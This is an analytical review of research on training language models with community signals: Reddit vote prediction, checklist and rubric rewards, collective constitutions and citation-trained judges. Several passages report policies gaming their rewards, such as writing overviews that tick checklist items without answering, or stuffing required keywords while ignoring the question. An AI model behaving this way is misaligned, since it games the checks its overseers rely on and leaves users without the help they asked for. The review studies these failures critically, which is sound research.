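Researchers have to hold the author's reputation and the time of posting constant to find out what voters reward in the text itself. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tried to do this in *The Language of Approval*, using 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020. They counted a post as high-scoring if it was in the top quarter for its community that month, and compared it with posts from the bottom half on the same day.

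They could not randomise wording, so they adjusted for other causes in two steps. First, they estimated each post's chance of a high score without looking at its text. They based this estimate on the age of the author's account and, over an earlier two-week period, how often the author posted, how often moderators removed those posts, and what scores and awards the posts usually received. Then they compared posts from the same community that had similar estimated chances, also adjusting for the day and hour.

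Each result is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a high score change when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The sample had three comparison posts for every high-scoring one, so the last column below starts from a 25% chance of a high score.

| Feature that rises by one standard deviation | Odds ratio | New chance of a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invites broad discussion, rather than asking for narrow help | 1.43 | 32% |
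| Ease of reading | 1.40 | 32% |
| Words for positive emotion | 1.04 | 26% |
| Hedging words such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24% |
| Conjunctions | 0.92 | 23% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Three features have large effects, and each of the others has little effect on its own. Nearly all the features concern style or the kind of post. The researchers had no measure of accuracy, so we can't tell from the results whether voters reward it. Posts from accounts less than 90 days old still had 6% lower odds of a high score after all the adjustments. Clear writing helped these newcomers more than it helped established members, with an odds ratio of 1.65 compared with 1.40.

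The causal claim depends on the researchers having measured every important factor. They calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to explain more than 15% of the remaining variation to erase the main effects, and they call this implausibly strong. But the strongest factor they measured explained about 12%, so one that strong is less implausible than they suggest. Images are one candidate for such a factor, since the analysis covers only text, and a post consisting of a funny image and a short title would count as very readable.

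The penalty for questions shows how approval and usefulness can differ. Someone with a broken computer needs an answer and gains little from an upvote, but voters tend to pass over plain requests for help. The researchers warn that optimising for upvotes is not the same as optimising for usefulness to the person posting. If a chatbot learned to avoid questions in general, it would also ask its users for clarification less often, which the voters did not intend.

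### How much of a vote a model can read from the text

Prediction studies usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comment that the community valued than to a randomly chosen one that it didn't, with ties counting as half. For example, if three valued comments get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two others get 0.5 and 0.2, the model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

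*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 75,000 Reddit comments from 15 communities, covering games, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half the comments scored in the top 5% of their community, and the other half scored below the 70th percentile. The researchers left out everything in between.

| Method | Best AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Low toxicity as a sign of value | 0.45 |
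| DialogRPT, a 2020 model trained to predict Reddit scores | 0.59 |
| Large language model with instructions only (GPT-4o) | 0.62 |
| Simple statistical model of text features, one per community | 0.69 |
| Small language model with extra training (Gemma-3-4B) | 0.71 |
| Encoder, a model trained to classify text rather than write it, one per community (ModernBERT) | 0.74 |

The table shows how GPT-4o and Gemma scored when given each comment, the comment it replied to, and the community's name and description. Given only the comment itself, GPT-4o scored 0.58 and Gemma scored 0.65.

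Training on a community's votes clearly helps, but the table probably exaggerates the gap between the encoder and the prompted models. The prompted models answered only yes or no, while the encoder gave graded scores. For yes/no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of valued comments that the model accepts and the share of other comments that it rejects. A model that accepts 20% of the valued comments and 6% of the others therefore scores 0.57. If the scores underlying its answers follow bell curves of equal width for the two groups, the AUROC of those scores would be about 0.70. Part of the gap may therefore come from too strict a threshold for accepting comments, and with simple instructions the prompted models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities valued. The comparison also used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini as the prompted models, none of which is close to the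 best models available in late 2026.

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references that only members would understand, apparently because it equated value with effort and politeness. It also sometimes accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or too simple for an expert community such as r/AskHistorians. In those cases the community's votes reflected accuracy, which the model missed because it generally favoured confident prose. The evidence is thin because it rests on a few hand-coded examples, but it fits the idea that votes from people who can check a claim are more useful than votes from people who can't.

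An AUROC of 0.74 means that the best model puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The text may determine more of a vote than this score suggests, since each community's encoder was trained on only about 4,000 comments and a better model might extract more from the text. The gain from adding the previous comment suggests that some of the missing information lies in the conversation. However, the test was easier than the task a reward model faces, because two answers from the same policy will often be much closer in quality than a community's best comments and its ordinary ones. When Goyal and colleagues counted only the top 1% of comments as valued, the encoder's AUROC rose to 0.79, and when they counted the top 10%, it fell to 0.70.

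Some of the remainder must come from timing, position and herding, which no reader could predict from the text. Measuring the limit of prediction would require several copies of the same forum, with the same comments starting from zero votes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a similar experiment with music, in which Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned listeners to one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own visible download counts for the same unknown songs. The visible counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Nobody seems to have run such a test on forum answers at a scale large enough to measure the limit.

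### One model for all communities, or one for each

The features that predict approval differ between communities, and the same feature can predict higher approval in one and lower approval in another. In the *VASTU* data, supportive and polite language was the strongest predictor of approval in advice communities but predicted slightly lower approval in gaming, science and politics. Writing in the first person predicted higher approval in advice communities, where members share their own experience, and lower approval in science. A single reward for all of Reddit could average out these differences.

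How much worse one pooled model predicts votes than separate models for each community depends on the type of model. The simple statistical model improved from 0.65 to 0.69 when each community had its own version, while ModernBERT improved only from 0.73 to 0.74, which is well within the spread between communities. The larger model can presumably infer the kind of community from the wording and adjust its predictions. In *The Language of Approval*, separate models averaged 0.73, against 0.65 for one pooled model, with the biggest gains in communities whose language is far from the Reddit average, such as the horror-fiction forum r/nosleep. In ten communities, many of them devoted to memes or pictures, the pooled model did better by 0.10 to 0.17. A developer with votes from a small or mostly visual community may be better off pooling them with votes from other communities.

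### What communities write down

Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan compared two records of what a community wants, its votes and its written rules, in the five communities where their models predicted scores best. They checked each sentence of the rules for the features that raised scores. Most rules concerned what members may post, how to format it and how to behave. For instance, r/DnD requires a description of at least 400 characters with an image, and r/worldnews bans misleading titles and words in capitals. The rules covered clarity and civility, but almost none mentioned using numbers, comparisons or explanations of cause, all of which slightly raised a post's chances of a high score. The researchers call this a "policy-practice gap".

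Five communities are too few to generalise from, and the researchers chose them because their votes were unusually predictable. Still, there is reason to expect such a gap elsewhere, because moderators enforce written rules by removing posts, so voters mostly choose among posts that comply. *VASTU* excludes removed comments. A reward model fitted to votes like these has few violations to learn the rules from, so a developer who wants the policy to follow the rules would have to supply them separately, for instance as a checklist.

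A language model may fail to apply a rule even when the rule is written down. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested models on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which tells editors to describe disputes without taking sides. In one task, the models judged whether an edit was biased and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some labelled too many edits as biased and others too few, as if they applied different standards of neutrality.

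In the second task, the models rewrote biased passages, and the researchers compared their edits with those of Wikipedia editors. The models removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but they also changed much that the editors had left alone, including grammar. For example, if an editor deletes ten words and a model deletes eight of those plus thirty others, the model has made 80% of the editor's deletions, but only about a fifth of its own deletions match the editor's.

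People hired online to compare the rewrites rated the models' version more neutral than the editors' in 70% of cases and more fluent in 61%. The raters weren't necessarily mistaken, because the models sometimes applied the policy more thoroughly than the editors had. But the editors change as little as they need to, and a model trained on these raters' votes would learn to change more. The 64% figure describes models from 2024 and is probably too low for current ones, but better models wouldn't remove the difference between lay raters and editors.

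A neutrality policy is harder to apply than a rule about working links because, although it is written down, each application needs judgement. The version of such a rule that a model learns depends on who the raters are.

### From predicting votes to training on them

A prediction study can show that a community's approval follows a pattern that a model can learn from text. An AUROC well above 0.5 on unseen comments means that votes are not purely random. Goyal and colleagues suggest using such predictors as reward models, but *VASTU* doesn't test this, and *The Language of Approval* doesn't compare its predictions with human judgements of quality.

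Training on such a score also moves the policy away from the texts people voted on, which Gao and colleagues suspected had caused the eventual fall in their experiments. Ease of reading is an example. The study of Reddit posts measured it with the Flesch formula, which uses only sentence length and the number of syllables per word. If the study's odds ratio of 1.40 per standard deviation held at any distance, making a post five standard deviations easier to read would raise its chance of a high score from 25% to 64%. A policy could make its text that easy to read by using very short words in three-word sentences, but no community has voted for such writing. The estimate is sound for the range of writing that people produce, but it can't be relied on far outside that range.

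Even a perfect predictor of votes would reproduce the voters' errors, including those they copy from each other. A judge that learns to predict citations has the same problem. Testing whether a higher score still means a better answer requires training a policy on the score and then measuring the quality of its answers in some other way.

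## Training experiments with checklists and group-written principles

Checklist feedback training puts written requirements directly into the reward. In most experiments so far, a language model wrote the checklists, so the results are evidence about the method and not about any community's judgement. In a few experiments, physicians or members of the public wrote them.

### How an instruction becomes a preference pair

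In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Four small models of different sizes answered each instruction, which gave a mix of good and bad answers. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then used the instruction and the answers to list the ways an answer could fail. It wrote each one as a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100.

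When the model writes a list directly from the instruction, without sample answers, the list tends to repeat the instruction. The researchers compared 50 pairs of lists by hand and preferred the ones based on sample answers in 56% of cases and the direct ones in 38%. The biggest difference was that direct lists more often combined several demands in one item.

Next, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction, and the 72-billion-parameter model judged both answers on every item. The items are yes/no questions, but the judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times per item, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a small program could check an item exactly, such as whether a keyword appears, the researchers counted a pass as 100 and a fail as 0, and averaged this with the judge's score.

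One instruction was to make a sentence with "dense". Its checklist had two items specific to that instruction and a third that the researchers added to every checklist. Suppose answer A is "The fog was so dense that we missed the turning", and answer B is a paragraph on how to write a sentence with "dense". The example below uses the real weights and invented scores.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
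| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the word "dense" | 100 | 99 (program 100, judge 98) | 98 (program 100, judge 96) |
| Is coherent and grammatical | 75 | 96 | 90 |
| Addresses the request directly, in a fitting tone | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Weighted average | | 96.7 | 67.5 |

Viswanathan and colleagues added the third item, which they call a "universal requirement", because training in their first trials sometimes produced models that wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview can touch on everything in a checklist without doing what the user asked. Without the third item, the two answers in the example would score 97.7 and 94.6, so B would lose only 3.1 points by not answering. The researchers don't report how common the overviews were before or after they added the item.

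Finally, they kept the 40% of pairs in which the two answers differed most on at least one item, marked the higher-scoring answer as chosen, and trained the policy with DPO. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so once a pair is in the training set, a 3-point lead counts as much as a 29-point lead.

Grading took about four days on a machine with eight high-end processors, while the training itself took about three hours. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, but the results got worse on vaguer constraints. Using more scores reduces the random part of the judge's error but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

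### Results against other rewards

The researchers trained the same policy with several other rewards and tested all the versions on five benchmarks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two of them, IFEval and FollowBench. IFEval has about 540 instructions with constraints that a program can check. FollowBench adds constraints step by step and uses a language model to judge whether an answer meets them. InFoBench splits each instruction into requirements and also uses a language model to judge whether the answer meets them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests and measure how often a judge prefers the answer to one from a version of GPT-4.

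| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval, average | InFoBench | FollowBench, share of constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Imitating the 72B model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork, a ready-made reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
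| The 72B judge, rating four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| The 72B judge, giving one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| The 72B judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only checklists improved every score, but the paper's title is stronger than the table supports. Skywork did slightly better than checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM and the four general qualities also beat checklists. ArmoRM nearly matched checklists on InFoBench. Checklists gained only 1.3 points on IFEval, and the researchers warn that small differences on that benchmark are probably noise. Checklists have the clearest advantage on FollowBench, where every other method made the policy worse.

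The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because both used the same judge, a nearly identical prompt and 25 samples, but only one had a checklist. Their scores differ by 8 points on InFoBench and 3.4 on IFEval. Splitting the judgement into items must therefore have made much of the difference, and the gains can't simply come from a large model teaching a small one.

The results were less clear for the raw version of the model, which had not been trained as an assistant. Training with checklists barely changed its Arena-Hard score (19.6 before, 19.4 after), but the score rose to 23.1 when the researchers removed the small programs from the grading.

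On FollowBench, checklists helped most with what the benchmark calls content constraints, such as a requirement that an answer about how new economic data might affect interest rates also consider inflation. The share of these prompts on which the policy met every constraint rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training on Skywork's scores lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a list makes the policy attend to the whole instruction. However, an answer can satisfy this kind of checklist item by discussing inflation, even if what it says about inflation is wrong.

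Checklist scores were also worse than the reward models at predicting which of two answers people preferred. On the harder chat questions of the RewardBench test, they picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. On safety questions they scored 71.4% and Skywork 93.0%, and the researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training. But models trained with checklist scores followed instructions with many constraints better than models trained with Skywork. A model's accuracy at predicting votes, which the Reddit studies measured, is therefore only a rough guide to how well it would work as a reward.

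### Whether the skill carries over to new requirements

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that a policy trained on 25 kinds of constraint learns to follow just those 25 rather than constraints in general. By mid-2025 even models with 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval, which has 25 constraint templates. The researchers therefore built IFBench, with 58 new constraints that a program can check. They collected some from users of language models and wrote others by hand. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

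The researchers also wrote 29 further constraints for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's. They appended up to six constraints to each ordinary prompt, and the reward was a weighted count of the constraints the answer met. After training with GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu went from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Training therefore improved the model's performance on constraints it had never practised, though it still failed on more than half of them.

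Training carries over best to constraints similar to the training constraints. A policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range than the test's worked at least as well as training on the same range. Variety generally helped, and training on five or six constraints at once improved results even though IFBench never combines more than two.

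The constraint-only reward lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model answers general requests, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, the user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and also required certain keywords, bold type and a minimum length. The model filled the page with the keywords in bold and never mentioned the shop.

To fix this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a conventional reward model. An answer that met some constraints gained a point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6. They describe the loss in constraint following as slight, but the IFBench score was about 30, so roughly three quarters of the improvement on new constraints had gone. The two runs differed in other settings too, and longer training might have recovered some of that improvement. *From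 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of training with checklists, supports the general idea of combining rewards. It describes work in which a mix of exact checks and checklist scores beat either one alone.

Viswanathan and colleagues saw no such fall on AlpacaEval. A likely reason is that their lists covered the request itself as well as its constraints, and the universal requirement penalised answers that ignored the request. The important factor, then, is how much of the target the list covers, which is separate from how easy each item is to check.

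In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) extended checklists to assistants that hold long conversations and use tools such as search engines and booking systems. GPT-5 read 8,000 conversations and wrote a checklist for each turn, for about ten cents per conversation. Each item included a condition for passing, examples of failure and a note of which other items had to come first. In one conversation, the payment for a van exceeds the user's target of $500, and the assistant passes an item if it proposes something cheaper instead of going ahead with a caption for the van. The tools were simulated using recorded replies, or replies from a language model when no recorded one matched.

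Training on these lists gave better results than imitating the same conversations. The score rose from 18.4 to 26.8 on a test of customer service tasks (τ²-Bench), from 26.8 to 36.5 on the multi-turn part of another tool-use test (BFCL-V4), and from 55.3 to 68.2 on a third (ToolSandbox). Zhang and colleagues did not compare checklists with another reward, so part of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. The trained model did better than the model that judged it on two of the three tests, so a judge can evidently recognise a good step that it would often fail to take itself.

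Zhang and colleagues also found that finer feedback can harm training. When they credited each checklist item to the individual steps that led to it, the policy improved faster at first, but training then collapsed. With one reward for the whole conversation, the policy kept improving. They attribute the collapse to errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which average out over a whole conversation but can mislead the policy when each step gets its own reward.

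### Lists that physicians wrote

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, lets researchers directly compare checklists written by experts with checklists written by a model. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote for them, roughly ten per conversation. A language model applies the criteria, so the clinicians' judgement affects the scores through the criteria they chose to write.

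Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a judge scored them, and the GRPO algorithm used the scores to update the model. The runs differed only in the source of the score.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
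| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written list, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' list | 34.8% |
| Model-written list, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When the model had seen a reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct, it wrote lists at least as useful as the physicians', though the difference of 1.1 points is too small to support a strong conclusion. Without the reference answer, the model's lists were worse by 3.9 points and barely better than a single mark from a judge that had seen the reference. Expert knowledge clearly helps, but the experts apparently don't have to write the items themselves. This is encouraging for communities that have a large archive of good answers but little interest in writing rules.

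HealthBench favours checklists to some extent, because it scores answers on the same kind of criteria as the physicians' lists used in training. Gunjal and colleagues therefore also trained a model on science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with fixed correct answers. It scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on single marks. The corresponding gain on HealthBench, with a separate set of medical questions, was 31%.

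Their medical lists also show that a weighted average can reward a dangerous answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. By the standard formula the full requirement is 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The list has seven items, each weighted by class: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall to avoid (0.9). Suppose an answer applies the formula, shows the steps, uses the patient's data and comments on the severity, but recommends all 780 units. It passes four items with a combined weight of 2.7 out of 5.3, so it earns a reward of 0.51 even though its dose is about five times the recommended one. If no other answer in the batch gets the dose right, training could make this answer more likely.

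Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the judge read the whole list and gave one mark, perhaps because a judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. Tuning the weights seems to matter less. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. A generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", also did worse than lists made for each prompt.

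### Principles from a thousand Americans

A community may want to set general principles instead of a checklist for each prompt. The best-known attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the national population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced a lot of junk input.

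The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers provided 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add one. The process produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that training could not meet, 275 statements remained.

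To choose among these, the researchers first had a program sort the participants into groups that voted alike. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a consensus score:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

This is a form of bridging. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 85% of all participants agree, but its consensus score is only 0.59. A statement that 75% of the larger group and 98% of the smaller one agree with has less overall support, about 83%, but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. The researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic already used.

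*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is partly fair. A majority in one group can't pass a statement that most of the other group rejects, but a minority spread across both groups has no such protection. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement and everyone else agrees with it, it scores 0.81 and passes easily.

The researchers then merged similar statements from the public and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic uses to train on such principles, a language model reads two answers and a principle and picks the answer that better fits the principle. These choices replace human votes in training.

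Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's constitution, and the other used Anthropic's own (the "standard constitution" in the paper). About half of the ideas appear in both. The public's constitution puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it describes what to do more often than what to avoid.

The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. This fits the public's principles, but only one model was trained on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They rated one model slightly more harmless, equivalent to it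 winning 53% of comparisons, but the paper labels this result "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model did better.

The public model's answers to political questions were slightly less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, which led the model to decline to give an opinion more often. The experiment aimed to produce a model that behaves as people say it should, rather than one that copies their opinions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

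None of these tests measured whether the public model follows its principles. Huang and colleagues say they had no method for this, and according to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such constitutions, nobody had yet investigated it for any specific principle. Many of the principles would be hard to test. "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" gives a judge almost nothing to check, and it is hard to know what would count as evidence of "the least jealousy towards humans". Others are more specific, such as asking for clarification when a question is unclear.

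Later work on public input has been modest, and some of it tries to make the public's wishes more precise. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines those wishes with expert knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, or giving them templates, to help them write principles specific enough to apply.

### Why written rules suit checklists

A vote covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether the answer broke a particular rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) abandoned a plan to test programs that check whether answers follow instructions on a dataset of answer pairs with one answer marked as better, because "preference does not indicate instruction following". The better answer may still break the instruction. The paper instead built a new dataset that records whether the answer meets each constraint.

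An answer's checklist score also depends only on the answer and the list, so adding a third answer can't reverse the order of the first two, although it can under the Borda count. When a policy does badly, the developer can see which item it fails and whether the problem lies in the policy, the judge or the item.

The method moves disagreement within a group to the writing of the list, where people have to settle which items go in and how much each counts before training starts. This helps by making the choices visible and open to argument, but it also gives a good deal of power to whoever edits the list. In the experiment with the American public, the researchers decided which statements to merge, how to reword them and how many to keep. They did not ask participants which principles mattered most, and they left conflicts between principles to the model.

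Conflicts between explicit rules are easier to find in advance than conflicts between broad principles. Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of constraints that contradict each other and never put two conflicting ones in the same prompt. A group can do the same with rules about length, sources or format, but not with "be kind" and "be honest". Whether those principles conflict depends on the question, and two members who agreed on both may disagree about the answer.

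## Training experiments with community preferences

A group's citations, votes and replies show what its members responded to, which can be quite different from what they say they want in a checklist. In March 2026, researchers published two experiments that trained models on this kind of behaviour, one using citations between scientific papers and the other using posts that online communities had accepted. In both, language models clearly preferred the trained model's output to its starting model's, but a simpler method that doesn't use the community's preferences seems to account for most of the gain.

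### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues wanted a model that could recognise and propose research ideas with high potential impact. They define a paper's impact as its expected total number of citations. Citations are therefore their target by definition, but a proxy for anyone who cares more about whether findings are true or useful.

The first step was to train a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, 83% of them from physics. A pair qualified if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count, so 18 citations against 10 qualified but 38 against 30 did not. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO updates the model.

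In testing, the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the more-cited paper both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. This rule explains some of the larger gains. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 5.3% to 61.9%. But a judge that picked a paper at random and kept that choice in both orders would score 50%, so most of that rise could come from learning to be consistent.

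The main model, Qwen3-30B, started from a much better position. The table gives its scores before and after training.

| What the judge has to predict | Pairs | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations, papers from the same years and fields as in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
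| Peer-review scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (news, social media, blogs, policy documents) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%. The trained judge's lead is only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be due to chance. But the judge is much smaller and cheaper to run, which matters when computing the reward takes many thousands of comparisons.

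The gain on 2025 papers is good evidence that the judge had not simply memorised which papers became famous. Training also raised its score from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, which appeared after the starting model's release. Transfer between fields is weaker. A judge trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. The patterns that predict citations are therefore partly shared between fields and partly specific to each field.

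All these pairs, like the Reddit comments in *VASTU*, are easier to tell apart than the ideas a reward model has to compare during training. In the first test, the more-cited paper has at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The peer-review test pairs papers from the top tenth of scores with papers from the bottom tenth.

### What the judge responds to

In one of the correct predictions that Tong and colleagues print, the judge chose Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting structured information from text. Its written reasoning included the fame of the brand and the media attention that Google's reports get. These are sound grounds for predicting citations, but they don't show whether the report's ideas are good.

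To find out how much of the gain came from such cues, the researchers assembled 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and from the same quarter and subfield, and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across both sets and two model sizes. A well-known author or a fashionable subfield therefore can't explain the whole gain, though the papers in a pair could still have different co-authors.

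The online attention result is harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues present it as evidence that the judge's taste carries over to other measures of community approval, but they also point out that the attention score doesn't measure scientific quality. A judge that had learned only what gets noticed would do well on both citations and attention. The transfer to peer review is better evidence that the judge has some sense of quality, since reviewers have to read the paper, although a weak sense of quality would be enough to tell the best tenth of submissions from the worst.

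### Rewarding ideas by tournament

The second step was to train a policy to propose ideas. The policy receives the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes eight ideas for each of 4,000 such papers. The eight are compared in pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This takes 28 comparisons per paper, or about 112,000 for one pass through the training papers, far more than a panel of scientists could make.

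Suppose there are four ideas, A, B, C and D, in order from best to worst, and the judge gets five of the six comparisons right but prefers D to A. The last two columns give the advantage that GRPO computes from the rewards.

| Idea | Beats | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the judge made no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, C | 2/3 | +1 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 2/3 | +1 | +0.45 |
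| C | D | 1/3 | −1 | −0.45 |
| D | A | 1/3 | −1 | −1.34 |

The mistake makes A look no better than B and D no worse than C. It also affects B and C, which weren't part of the wrong comparison, because it brings the rewards closer together and GRPO then stretches them by dividing by their standard deviation. Training still pushes all four ideas in the right direction. With eight ideas, a single mistake does less damage because it changes two rewards by 1/7 instead of 1/3. A repeated preference, such as one for grand claims, would not average out.

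The average reward in a tournament is always one half, since every comparison has one winner. It therefore stays the same during training, however much the ideas improve or get worse. To measure progress, the developer has to compare the trained model with the model from before training.

### Whether the ideas are better

Tong and colleagues made that comparison on 200 papers from the same months as the training papers and 200 later ones. For each paper, the trained policy and its starting model each proposed an idea, and three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which was better. The researchers repeated the procedure with a policy trained on the verdicts of the same small judge, Qwen3-4B, before that judge had learned from citations.

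| Reward used to train the 30B policy | Wins on papers from the training months | Wins on later papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge after citation training | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same judge before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A score of 50% would mean no improvement. The judge without citation training produced a gain of 23 points over that on the first set of papers and 20.5 on the second, compared with 31.5 and 33 for the judge trained on citations. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from a language model's general notion of a promising idea, refined by training. Citations do seem to add something, since the difference between the judges is 8.5 points on the first set (about two standard errors) and 12.5 on the second (about three).

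The evaluators are a weaker point, because they received the same instructions as the reward model, which asked which of two papers would have the higher citation count. The win rate therefore shows that a policy trained to write ideas that one language model favours on this question also writes ideas that three others favour. Tong and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that the three together pick the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But the abstract of a real paper usually describes work that somebody did. The policy writes its ideas as finished abstracts, and the printed examples from before and after training report successful experiments that never took place. An evaluator can judge how impressive these results would be, but not whether anyone could obtain them.

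The evaluators' reasons also suggest that they took the question about citations literally. In one example, the starting model proposed changing a model before reinforcement learning, and the trained policy proposed adding a bonus to the reward during training. GLM-5 preferred the second idea on the grounds that small changes to a reward are easier to adopt and so attract more citations. Gemini 3 Pro called the same idea more elegant and "better-branded".

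Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out any of the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from a different set, some from human experts and some from a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Between proposal and paper, the scores of the language model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the model's ideas lost the lead they had held as proposals.

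Human experts gave those first scores, so even experts can overrate a model's ideas on paper. A win rate on proposals is therefore weak evidence about the research that would follow. The result doesn't show that the citation-trained policy is worse than its starting model, because both are language models and their scores might fall equally.

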